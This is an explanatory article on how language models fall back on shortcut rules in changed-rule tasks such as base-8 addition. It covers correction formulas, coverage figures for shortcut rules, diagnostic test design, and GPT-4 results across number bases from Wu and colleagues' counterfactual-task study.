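# Shortcut learning by language models on tasks with changed rules, such as base-8 arithmetic

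## Changed-rule tasks, number bases and shortcut learning

Large language models learn from text in which almost all arithmetic is in base 10, Python lists start counting at 0, and chess games begin with the knights next to the rooks. To find out whether a model has learned a general procedure or only the usual version of it, researchers change one such rule and test the model again. Sometimes, as in base-8 addition, the model gets right answers by following a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples it has seen but fails on other inputs.

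A model might be shown two solved sums, 25+16=43 and 13+35=50, and asked to solve a new one. Both sums come from a prompt that Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* to study how models pick up altered arithmetic. Ordinary addition gives 41 and 48, but the answers shown are correct in base 8, where a column carries as soon as it reaches eight. In the first sum, the right-hand column is 5+6, which makes one eight with 3 left over, so the right-hand digit is 3 and 1 is carried. The left-hand column is then 2+1+1=4, giving 43. In the second sum, 3+5 makes exactly one eight, so the right-hand digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The left-hand column is then 1+3+1=5, giving 50.

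Other rules besides base 8 also produce these answers. "Add as usual, then add 2" turns the ordinary answers 41 and 48 into 43 and 50, and so does "add as usual, then add 2 if the last digits come to eight or more". Rounding the ordinary answer to the nearest ten fits the second sum but not the first. A third example, 60+16=76, rules out adding 2 every time, which would give 78, but it still fits the conditional rule. Ruling that out takes a sum like 54+36, where the left-hand column also overflows. The base-8 answer is 112, while the conditional rule gives 92.

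### Place value and carrying

In base 10, the places of a number are worth 1, 10 and 100, counting from the right. In base 8, they are worth 1, 8 and 64. So 25 in base 8 means 2×8+5, or 21 in base 10, and 16 means 8+6, or 14. Their sum is 35 in base 10, which is 4×8+3 and so is written 43 in base 8. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, and eight is written 10. A long run of solved sums with no 8 or 9 is therefore a strong hint about the base, though a rule like "add 2" does not use that hint.

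Base-8 addition can use the column method children learn at school. Columns are numbered from the right, starting at 0. Column *i* contains the digits *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ and receives a carry *c*ᵢ, with *c*₀ = 0, so its total is *s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ. If *s*ᵢ is below 8, the digit written is *s*ᵢ and the carry is 0; otherwise the digit is *s*ᵢ − 8 and the carry is 1. For 54+36, the first column gives 4+6=10, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The second gives 5+3+1=9, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 1, which becomes the leading digit of 112. Replacing 8 with 10 in these rules gives ordinary addition. Bases are attractive as a test because anyone who has the general procedure needs to change only one number.

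### Telling a model the rule, or showing it examples

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Few-shot examples are solved input-output pairs that come before the question in the prompt, and a zero-shot prompt has none. In-context learning is when a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

How much a model learns from the examples in its prompt is an open question. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded from a theoretical analysis that the examples serve more to identify a task than to teach one. If that is right, base-8 addition is an awkward case, because its examples look almost exactly like those of base-10 addition, a far more common task, and some, such as 60+16=76, are correct in both bases.

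A prompt can instead state the rule, such as "add these numbers in base 8", so that the model only has to apply the rule and doesn't have to infer it from examples. The two kinds of prompt also seem to use partly different components of the model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that did most to make a model perform a task. The top twenty heads for instructions and the top twenty for examples had seven heads in common in two models with 3 billion weights, and only four in two larger models. The tasks were simple mappings, such as naming a country's capital, so the finding may not extend to base 8. It is still a reason not to treat a result from one kind of prompt as evidence about the other.

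Experimenters also choose whether the model may write out its working before it answers. This working is called a chain of thought, and a prompt can elicit it with worked examples or with a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step". It matters a good deal in column addition. A model that must answer 25+16 in base 8 immediately has to produce the 4 of 43 before the 3, or together with it, although the 4 depends on a carry from the column that yields the 3. If the model can write out its working, it can start from the right, as a person would.

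### Counterfactual tasks

The standard name for a familiar task with a changed rule is "counterfactual task", which comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a task as a function *f*_w that takes an input *x* to an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the set of conditions assumed in the task. For addition, *f* is the operation, *x* is the pair of numbers, and *w* includes the base. If *x* is (25, 16), the output is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. The default world is the set of conditions behind most instances of the task in written text. A counterfactual task keeps *f* and changes *w*.

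Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks on this pattern. In one, the model works with an invented programming language that matches Python except that it counts list positions from 1. In another, it judges whether chess openings are legal after the knights and bishops have swapped places. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on both versions of a task, while one whose procedure suits only the default rules should do worse when they change. This holds only if the two versions are equally hard, and Wu and colleagues conceded that there may be no objective way to check. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 has one more digit symbol.

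The word "counterfactual" can mislead here because it usually suggests "what if" questions about events, such as what would have happened if the match had been dry. Some research on language models uses it that way, for a changed event in an otherwise ordinary world. Base-8 arithmetic doesn't require imagining a different past, and 25+16=43 doesn't contradict any fact, since it is a true statement in a less common notation.

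Programmers have long used base 8 because each of its digits stands for exactly three binary digits, so models will have seen it in training, though less often than base 10. Wu and colleagues defined their changed worlds only as departures from the default, and did not claim that base 8 was new to models. All the models they tested did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which they put down to 8 and 16 being more common in text. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, show a similar pattern. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), reports that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts and under 3% for every other shift. Base 8 is therefore a fairly easy test, because a model may pass it by having read a lot of base-8 arithmetic,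 and even a model that fails will have seen some.

### Shortcut learning

The idea of a shortcut is older than in-context learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows in pastures but fail to recognise one on a beach, because it relies on the grass.

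In one example of shortcut learning, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to go by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars, as would recognizing the shapes, which the experimenters intended.

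Geirhos and colleagues classified decision rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcut rules work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three. The researchers added that the network could not have determined from the pictures which of the successful rules was the intended one.

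That last point applies in full when the "training set" is a handful of sums in a prompt. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) applied an extreme version of it from philosophy to language models. The philosophical example involves a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. However many of these sums they have done, their answers don't show which of the two operations they were following. Barman and colleagues concluded that success on a finite set of test questions does not by itself show that a model has acquired the rule.

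This argument is logically hard to fault, but it counts equally against any child who has learned to add. An experiment can use a weaker standard. The experimenter lists the rival rules that a model might plausibly follow and includes diagnostic items, which are questions to which those rules give different answers. For example, 60+16 distinguishes base 8 from "always add 2" but not from base 10.

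The explanation of why shortcuts arise applies less well here. Geirhos and colleagues traced them partly to the training process, which favours simple functions and puts little pressure on a network to learn other predictors once one works. A model reading a prompt is not being trained, so its tendency to "add 2" must come from habits it already has. Models can still pick up shortcuts from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), researchers planted misleading cues in a prompt's examples, and the models used them without any change to their weights. Song and colleagues call such shortcuts acquired, and contrast them with instinctive ones, which a model brings from its training whatever the examples show. Falling back on base 10 is instinctive in this sense. "Add 2" seems to combine an instinctive base-10 sum with an adjustment acquired from the examples.

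"Always add 2" fails on ordinary base-8 sums, even with no shift in the kind of question, so under the 2020 scheme it is closer to overfitting than to a shortcut. Work on changed rules uses the word "shortcut" a little more loosely. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023), for example, applies it to a model-written instruction to add 2 to some sums and 22 to others, which is right for only some of the possible inputs.

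### What a wrong answer can hide

A wrong answer in base 8 can come from at least three different failures. The model may ignore the changed rule and add in base 10. It may have inferred a rule that is only partly right. Or it may have the right rule and slip while carrying it out, for example by forgetting a carry. Worked through on the sums above, with "always add 2" as the partial rule, the three failures give these answers:

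| Sum | Correct in base 8 | Changed rule ignored | Partial rule: always add 2 | Slip: carry from the last column forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25+16 | 43 | 41 | 43 | 33 |
| 13+35 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 78 | 76 |
| 54+36 | 112 | 90 | 92 | 102 |

Only the last sum exposes all three. The first two hide the partial rule completely, and the third hides everything else.

Wu and colleagues paired each task with a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the changed condition, to detect models that had ignored the rule. For number bases, they asked which number comes next. In base 8, the number after 17 is 20, so a model that answers 18 has not taken in the instruction. If a model passes the check but still gets the sums wrong, the problem is in applying the rule.

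Even so, a model can read a condition correctly and then ignore it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave models well-known puzzles with a decisive change. In one, a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so the population could never grow. A reasoning model (one trained to write long chains of thought) reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and solved the familiar Fibonacci problem. To distinguish models that misread a condition from those that overrode it, Jang and colleagues had another language model judge from the opening of each solution whether it had read the condition correctly, and scored only the solutions that had. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B read the condition correctly in 82% of attempts and solved 49% of those. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, were 76% and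 59%. The solving rates have margins of error of around seven points, so the comparison between the two models is only suggestive. It is much clearer that both models often read the condition correctly and still went wrong.

Models are mainly at risk of using a partial rule when they have to infer the rule from examples, but they can misapply even a rule they were given or inferred correctly. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) tested models on proposing rules from examples and then applying those rules to new cases. The models were good at proposing rules but poor at applying them, especially when that took complex, recursive steps. Models show the same weakness in ordinary addition when the numbers are long. Barman and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect on sums up to the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

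A slip is sometimes hard to distinguish from a partial rule. A model that omits a carry once in twenty sums has slipped. If it omits the carry every time, it may be following a different rule that has no carrying, but its answers alone are not enough to tell whether it is doing that or repeating the same slip.

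## Why wrong rules can give right answers in base-8 addition

Adding two-digit numbers in base 8 always gives an answer that is 0, 2, 20 or 22 more than the ordinary base-10 answer, depending only on which columns carry in base 8. "Add 2" and "add 22" are natural mistakes because each gives the right answer for some sums.

### The correction formula

In the column method from the previous section, with *B* in place of 8 for any base from 2 to 10, the digit written in column *i* is

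*d*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ − *B* × *c*ᵢ₊₁

To compare this answer with the base-10 one, read its digits as an ordinary decimal number, so that *d*ᵢ counts for 10ⁱ times its value. The digits *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ then contribute exactly the ordinary sum, and the carries contribute the rest. In base 8, a carry out of the units column takes 8 away from that column and puts 1 in the next, where a decimal reader counts it as 10. The total rises by 2. A carry out of the second column does the same thing one place further left, so the total rises by 20. For two-digit numbers in any base up to 10,

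correct answer = ordinary sum + (10 − *B*) × *c*₁ + 10 × (10 − *B*) × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is 1 if the units column carries, *c*₂ is 1 if the second column carries, and each is otherwise 0. Here is the formula at work in base 8:

| Sum | Ordinary sum | Units column carries? | Second column carries? | Correction | Base-8 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 76 | no | no | 0 | 76 |
| 25+16 | 41 | yes | no | 2 | 43 |
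| 60+30 | 90 | no | yes | 20 | 110 |
| 75+7 | 82 | yes | yes | 22 | 104 |
| 76+76 | 152 | yes | yes | 22 | 174 |

Each extra column adds a term ten times as large as the last, so three-digit sums in base 8 have eight possible corrections, from 0 to 222. For two-digit sums, the possible corrections are 0, 1, 10 and 11 in base 9, and 0, 3, 30 and 33 in base 7.

One carry is thus enough to identify the base if the solver knows that the task is addition in some base, but a model may still fail to identify it. *Patterns Over Principles* (2025), a study of inductive reasoning in language models, includes a transcript in which a model is given the base-7 sums 34+62=126, 56+30=116 and 22+25=50. These answers exceed the decimal sums by 30, 30 and 3, which all point to base 7. The model guessed base 8, calculated 116, 106 and 47, and concluded that its guess fitted the examples, although none of the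 three answers matched.

### When a detour through base 10 is exact

A solver can also use the formula as a method, by adding in base 10 and then correcting the result. This requires checking whether the last digits add up to at least eight, and whether the first digits plus any carry do too. The method always gives the right answer if the solver makes both checks, but skipping them turns it into a shortcut.

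In their study of function induction, Ye and colleagues wrote a short program of this kind as a guess at what a model might be doing internally. It has one branch for sums like 13+35, where correcting 48 to 50 changes both digits, and another for sums like 25+16, where correcting 41 to 43 changes only the last digit. Both corrections are +2 in the formula, but they may be different operations for a model that produces its answer digit by digit. The program has no branch for a carry out of the second column because the experiment used only sums with two-digit answers in both bases. It is equivalent to the earlier rule of adding 2 if the last digits total eight or more, which is correct for those sums but wrong for 54+36.

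Another indirect method is to convert the numbers to base 10 and back. In a transcript from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model has to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It converts them to 48 and 35, adds these to get 83, and converts 83 back to 146. The formula also gives 146, because the ordinary sum is 116 and only the second column carries, which makes the correction 30.

Wu and colleagues used the word "shortcut" for mapping a changed task back to its default version. For example, a model asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key might recall the melody in the usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. The researchers argued that the extra step makes the task harder, but also that relying on it may be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. They thought shortcuts were less likely with changes of number base than with more superficial changes, such as swapping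 one noun for another.

It seems better to separate whether a method gives the right answer on every input from whether it depends on base 10. The conversion method used for 66 and 50 does both. A model that uses it may be slower and have more chances to make mistakes, but it isn't following a wrong rule. The formula also supports Wu and colleagues' view that a change of base is hard to bypass, because a solver who corrects an ordinary sum still needs the base-8 carries, and finding them is most of the work of adding in base 8 directly. Correcting the sum saves effort only if the solver skips the checks.

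A solver also cannot recover the carries from the base-10 sum alone. Both 25+16 and 30+11 equal 41 in base 10, but in base 8 the answers are 43 and 41. Any rule that uses only the base-10 sum must therefore get at least one of them wrong.

### How often each shortcut is right

A rule's coverage is the share of possible inputs for which it gives the right answer. Base 8 has 56 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 77, which make 3,136 ordered pairs to add. The coverage figures below are original calculations, not published results, and assume that every pair is equally likely.

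Of the 64 possible pairs of last digits, 28 add up to eight or more and produce a carry. First digits run from 1 to 7, which gives 49 pairs. Of these, 28 add up to eight or more on their own, and 34 do so with a carry from the last digits. So 36×21 = 756 sums have no carry, 28×15 = 420 have a carry only from the last digits, 36×28 = 1,008 have one only from the first digits, and 28×34 = 952 have carries from both.

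Experimenters rarely use all the pairs, and their choice of sums changes every shortcut's coverage. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, which removes all sums without a carry. Ye and colleagues kept only sums with two-digit answers, which removes every sum whose second column carries. The table applies both restrictions to the same 3,136 pairs.

| Rule applied to the ordinary sum | All pairs (3,136) | Answer differs from base 10 (2,380) | Two-digit answer (1,176) |
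|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 24.1% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Always add 2 | 13.4% | 17.6% | 35.7% |
| Always add 20 | 32.1% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Always add 22 | 30.4% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Add 2 if the last digits reach eight | 37.5% | 17.6% | 100% |

A model that ignores the base would score zero on one of these tests and almost two-thirds on the other. Ye and colleagues noted this effect in their results, where their model got some base-8 sums right even when its prompt showed only base-10 addition. The conditional rule in the last row is more troubling, because it is wrong for most two-digit sums, yet no test limited to two-digit answers could expose it.

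More elaborate shortcuts do better. The best rule based only on the ordinary sum, which applies the most likely correction for each total, would be right on 86.8% of all pairs. A rule that checks whether the digits in each column total eight or more, but leaves the incoming carry out of that check, would reach 94.6%. It fails only when the first digits total exactly seven and a carry arrives, as in 35+46, where it gives 83 instead of 103. These wrong answers are easy to spot because they all begin with an 8, which is not a base-8 digit.

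The share of pairs that need each correction hardly depends on the base. In base 9, the decimal sum is already right for 24.3% of pairs, and it needs 1, 10 or 11 added for 14.6%, 31.3% and 29.9% of pairs, respectively.

### Examples that leave several rules standing

Suppose a prompt contains four solved sums: 54+36=112, 76+76=174, 47+53=122 and 65+27=114. Both columns carry in all four, so base-8 addition and "always add 22 to the decimal sum" fit equally well. So does the rule that GPT-4 wrote in Ye and colleagues' *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, which adds 22 if either number is 50 or more and 2 otherwise. "Add 22 if the last digits sum to eight or more, otherwise add nothing" also fits. Forty more sums in which both columns carry would not help to choose between base 8 and "always add 22".

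A single diagnostic item can do what those forty could not:

| New sum | Base 8 | Always add 22 | Add 22 if either number is 50 or more, otherwise 2 | Add 22 if the last digits reach eight, otherwise nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 76 | 98 | 98 | 76 |
| 25+16 | 43 | 63 | 43 | 63 |
| 60+30 | 110 | 112 | 112 | 90 |

Adding the example 60+16=76 to the prompt rules out "always add 22" and the rule based on size. The example 60+30=110 would be better because it rules out all three shortcuts. Even then, a solver could still use a rule that the second column always carries, which fits the original four sums and 60+30 but not 25+16.

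There is some evidence that models benefit from examples chosen in this way. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fit several plausible rules with prompts whose examples point more strongly to one, keeping the template, the number of examples and the distribution of test questions the same. The more informative examples led to higher accuracy on both tasks in the comparison, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

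Random sampling is a poor way to get examples that cover all four carry cases. Four sums drawn uniformly at random include all four cases only 7.6% of the time. The rarest case, in which only the units column carries, is missing from 56% of four-example prompts and 32% of eight-example prompts.

### Designing a test that can tell the rules apart

The obvious remedy is to sample each carry case separately in both the prompt and the test questions. Ye and colleagues did this in their error analysis, drawing 100 prompts for each branch of their program. Researchers who train small models on arithmetic have similar reasons to avoid uniform sampling. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, skewed its training data so that every number of carries from zero to seven was common. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small networks on uniformly sampled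 additions and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, which random sampling seldom produces. The networks remained generally accurate, but they did worse as the number of addends grew, especially on these sums.

Accuracy should also be reported for each case. A model that always adds 22 scores 40% on base-8 sums that exclude the no-carry case, and so does a model that knows the rule but makes mistakes on 60% of sums of every kind. When the cases are scored separately, the first model gets 100% where both columns carry and 0% elsewhere, while the second gets about 40% in each case. Four cases are the minimum. Of the 28 pairs of last digits that carry in base 8, 13 total eight or nine and would not carry in base 10. A model that relies on base-10 carrying would get exactly those wrong, so they are worth scoring separately, as are sums like 35+46, where the second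 column carries only because of the first.

Sums with more carries are not always harder, so a test should not be limited to them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of three versions of a model on addition problems sorted by carry structure. Accuracy was highest, 96.8% to 100%, on problems where a carry runs through every digit, and lowest, 65.6% to 73.8%, on problems whose digits suggest a long chain of carries but do not produce one. In base 8, a model that has learned to "correct" its sums could likewise fail mainly on sums that need no correction, and a test set without such sums would miss this.

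Longer numbers are a further check, because constant corrections are right for a much smaller share of pairs. For three-digit numbers in base 8, "always add 22" is right for only 7.5% of pairs, and the best constant, 200, is right for 18.1%. But length can also cause failures of its own. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) addressed this by changing one thing at a time. After training small models on two-digit addition, the experimenters tested them on the same range of numbers padded to three digits, then on true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds column, such as 241+320, and then on sums with one, such as 289+173. A base-8 test could copy this sequence. If accuracy falls as soon as the layout changes, the rule for carrying is probably not the cause.

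Long sums can also help separate slips from wrong rules. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treated slips as coin flips, assuming that a model errs with a fixed probability at each carry of a certain type, which occurs in about a fifth of columns. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 such carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first error. The fit was imperfect because several models were less likely to err at the last of these carries. Even so, errors that roughly fit the coin-flip pattern would point to slips rather than a wrong rule.

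### Why a model may prefer one fitting rule to another

If several rules fit every example, something other than the examples must decide between them. One influential account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The learner begins with a prior probability for each rule and updates it according to how well the rule predicts the examples:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

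Base-8 addition and "always add 22" both predict the four double-carry answers above with certainty. The last factor is therefore the same for both, and the examples don't change the prior odds between the two rules. Under "always add 22", the example 60+16=76 has a probability of zero, or close to zero if the learner allows for errors in the examples, so seeing it makes base-8 addition the more probable rule under almost any prior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into a part that comes from falling short of the ideal Bayesian predictor and a part that comes from uncertainty about which task the prompt contains. Even an ideal learner has the second kind of error, so a wrong answer after four ambiguous examples is not necessarily a failure of reasoning.

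Familiarity is one possible source of the prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on mixtures of tasks. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors, one that uses only the tasks seen in training and one that uses the whole family from which those tasks came. The networks behaved like the first predictor when trained on few tasks and like the second when trained on many. At intermediate levels of variety, longer training moved them back towards the first. By analogy, a language model trained on a lot of base-10 addition and little in other bases might give base 10 a very high prior, though researchers cannot directly measure the prior of a large commercial model.

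Simplicity can also affect which rule a model follows. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules about strings of zeros and ones: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three other bits. On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to copy the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. This design is nearly the same as the double-carry prompt followed by a diagnostic item. Deora and colleagues' Bayesian explanation is that a more flexible class of rules spreads its probability over more possible patterns, so it gives less to the one that actually appears.

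*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) traces a preference for simple rules to how language models are trained. It shows that the total error in predicting each item of a sequence from the items before it equals the length of a compressed code for that sequence. Training that reduces this error therefore favours learners that infer accurate and simple rules.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the trade-off into a prediction about when a network gives up a shortcut during training. Leaving out a constant, the cost of a rule after *N* examples is

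cost = *L*(rule) + *N* × (average extra bits per example)

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the extra bits are the price of its poor predictions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that base-8 addition takes 20 bits more to describe than "always add 22", and that the shortcut costs 4 extra bits per example. The full rule then becomes cheaper after five examples. If every example carries twice, the shortcut costs nothing extra and the full rule never catches up. In experiments on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, networks changed the features they relied on in the order the theory predicted. Those networks learned by changing their weights, so applying the equation to a prompt is a further step.

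Calling "add 22" simple also assumes that the learner already knows ordinary addition. Marty and colleagues acknowledged that the length of a description depends on what the learner already knows, and *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) argues that the choice of description language is itself part of a learner's bias. "Add, then add 22" is a short description for a learner with ordinary addition built in, but a complicated one for a calculator designed to work in base 8. Familiarity and simplicity may therefore be hard to separate in a language model.

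One of Deora and colleagues' experiments also supports this. Transformers trained on both simple and complex sequences preferred the simple explanation when it was sufficient, but those trained only on complex sequences did not. The preference also seems to weaken in more complex settings. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to propose hypotheses that explained a set of observations. The models managed in simple cases but struggled to find correct and simple hypotheses in complex ones. Language models are also not strictly Bayesian. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work showing that they violate a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the examples doesn't matter.

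## Comparing performance under the usual rule and a changed rule

If training leaves a model with a strong bias toward base 10, its accuracy should fall on problems in another base, even if the prompt states the base. Wu and colleagues measured such falls in 2023 in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are out of date. But the study is still the usual starting point, and the arguments about how to interpret its results apply equally to newer results.

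### GPT-4 in five number bases

Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 two-digit sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. The prompt named the base and listed its digits. Outside base 10, a model that ignored the base would score zero on the sums they chose.

The models saw the sums both with and without the added phrase "Let's think step by step". Without it, the prompt asked only that the response end with the result, and did not forbid working. The comparison is therefore between models that were encouraged to write out their working and models that were left to choose. GPT-4 had these accuracies:

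| Base | Sums, without the phrase | Sums, with the phrase | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

The other three models were about as good as GPT-4 at ordinary arithmetic. Each got at least 98.7% of the base-10 sums right without the extra phrase. None of them ever passed 33% in the other bases.

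The comprehension check gave the model 200 numbers in each base and asked for the number that comes after each one. Half ended in the base's highest digit, so the model had to carry, and half ended in 0, where it should not. GPT-4 got at least 90% right in every base. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap between the check and the sums, scoring 96.5% on the base-8 check and 8.3% on the base-8 sums. In such cases, misunderstanding the notation can't explain the low scores.

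The check is easier to pass than it looks, because a model that ignores the base still gets the numbers ending in 0 right and would score 50% in bases 8 and 9. PaLM-2 scored 51.5% and 53.5%, so it may have done poorly on addition in those bases only because it had not understood the instruction. The prompt for the check also included a hint, missing from the addition prompt, to count up through the preceding numbers. A model might therefore be able to count in base 9 but still revert to base 10 partway through a sum.

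Asking the models to write out their working had mixed effects. GPT-4 gained between 11 and 18 percentage points in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lost 22 in base 8, and PaLM-2 fell from 98.7% to 82.2% even in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggested that accuracy may fall because a model told to think step by step treats the task as harder than it is and overcomplicates it, or because the model has memorised answers that it cannot derive. For GPT-4 in base 8, a poor choice of method seems a more likely reason, since its accuracy rose to 97.3% once the prompt contained a single example of a good method.

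### Familiar bases and familiar numbers

GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity with a base mattered more than its closeness to base 10. The results were more mixed when GPT-4 had to work out chord fingerings on a retuned guitar. Of the altered tunings, it did best with drop-D, a popular alternative, but its accuracy with the others generally fell as they moved further from standard tuning.

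Wu and colleagues had no information about the models' training data, so they could only guess how common each base was in it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appeared in the public training set of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. They then asked the model to add and multiply numbers below 100, and compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with that on the least common tenth.

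With two solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was 29 percentage points for addition and 69 for multiplication. The model was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text. Frequency still correlated with accuracy after Razeghi and colleagues removed problems that contained frequent combinations of numbers, so recall of particular sums cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the gap may exist because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply.

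The frequency of the numbers cannot explain why accuracy is lower in base 9 than in base 10, because the same strings of digits appear in both. A prompt that asks for 25+16 looks the same in either base apart from the instruction, but addition in base 9 is rare.

Razeghi and colleagues also tested whether the model could infer the operation. They replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so only the examples showed that it meant addition. With four examples, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 21.8%. GPT-J-6B is weak by current standards, but the result shows how much harder even ordinary arithmetic can become when the prompt does not name the operation.

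### Longer sums and worked examples

Wu and colleagues went on to vary the length of the sums and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They did this only for GPT-4, and always encouraged it to write out its working:

| Sums and prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 3 digits, no examples | 56.8% | 32.2% | 87.1% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
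| 4 digits, no examples | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 digits, 1 example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 2 digits, 4 examples | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 digits, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the sums grew longer. GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, so it must have had some general procedure for that base. Memorised answers cannot explain this result, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, which are few enough for most to have appeared in training. Wu and colleagues instead took the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, reasoning that longer sums should make little difference to a model that has memorised the answers.

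Accuracy would also decline slowly on longer sums if GPT-4 were using a well-practised procedure. If every column has the same independent chance of going wrong, going from two columns to four squares the accuracy. In base 9, the square of 38.6% is 14.9%, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved on four-digit sums. In base 10, the square of 98.2% is 96.4%, and GPT-4's actual accuracy was lower than that. On this view, GPT-4 just made fewer mistakes per column in base 10, and its accuracy there was not unusually resistant to longer sums.

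The worked examples were solved sums with the column method written out. For 25+68 in base 11, the steps were to add 5 and 8 to get 12 (one eleven and 2 left over), write down the 2, carry the 1, and add 2, 6 and 1 to get 9, for an answer of 92. One such example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised it to 99.9%, the same as in base 10.

One example contains only two column sums, far too few to teach the base-8 addition table, so GPT-4 must already have learned most of it. The original score of 60.2% therefore reflected the method GPT-4 used more than its ability.

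Accuracy improved less in the other bases, levelling off at 88.4% in base 9. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute to the letters these bases use as digits. More examples raised accuracy in both to almost 90%.

Wu and colleagues concluded that more examples alone were unlikely to close the gap with base 10, and doubted that any prompt would close it completely. Both views were reasonable for bases 9, 11 and 16, but in base 8 the gap had already closed. The improvement from examples also depends on a prompt that states the base, demonstrates the method and lets the model write out its working, so it is weak evidence of how a model would perform when given only sums and answers.

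### Python lists that start at 1, and a rearranged chessboard

The rest of the eleven tasks covered programming, grammar, logic, directions, drawing, music, chess and the card game SET. GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of every task.

GPT-4 correctly predicted what a program would print 73.5% of the time in ordinary Python, but only 24.8% of the time in a changed version that numbers positions from 1 instead of 0, even when it worked step by step. On simple checks of the changed rule, such as picking out the fourth letter of a word, it was right 90.9% of the time.

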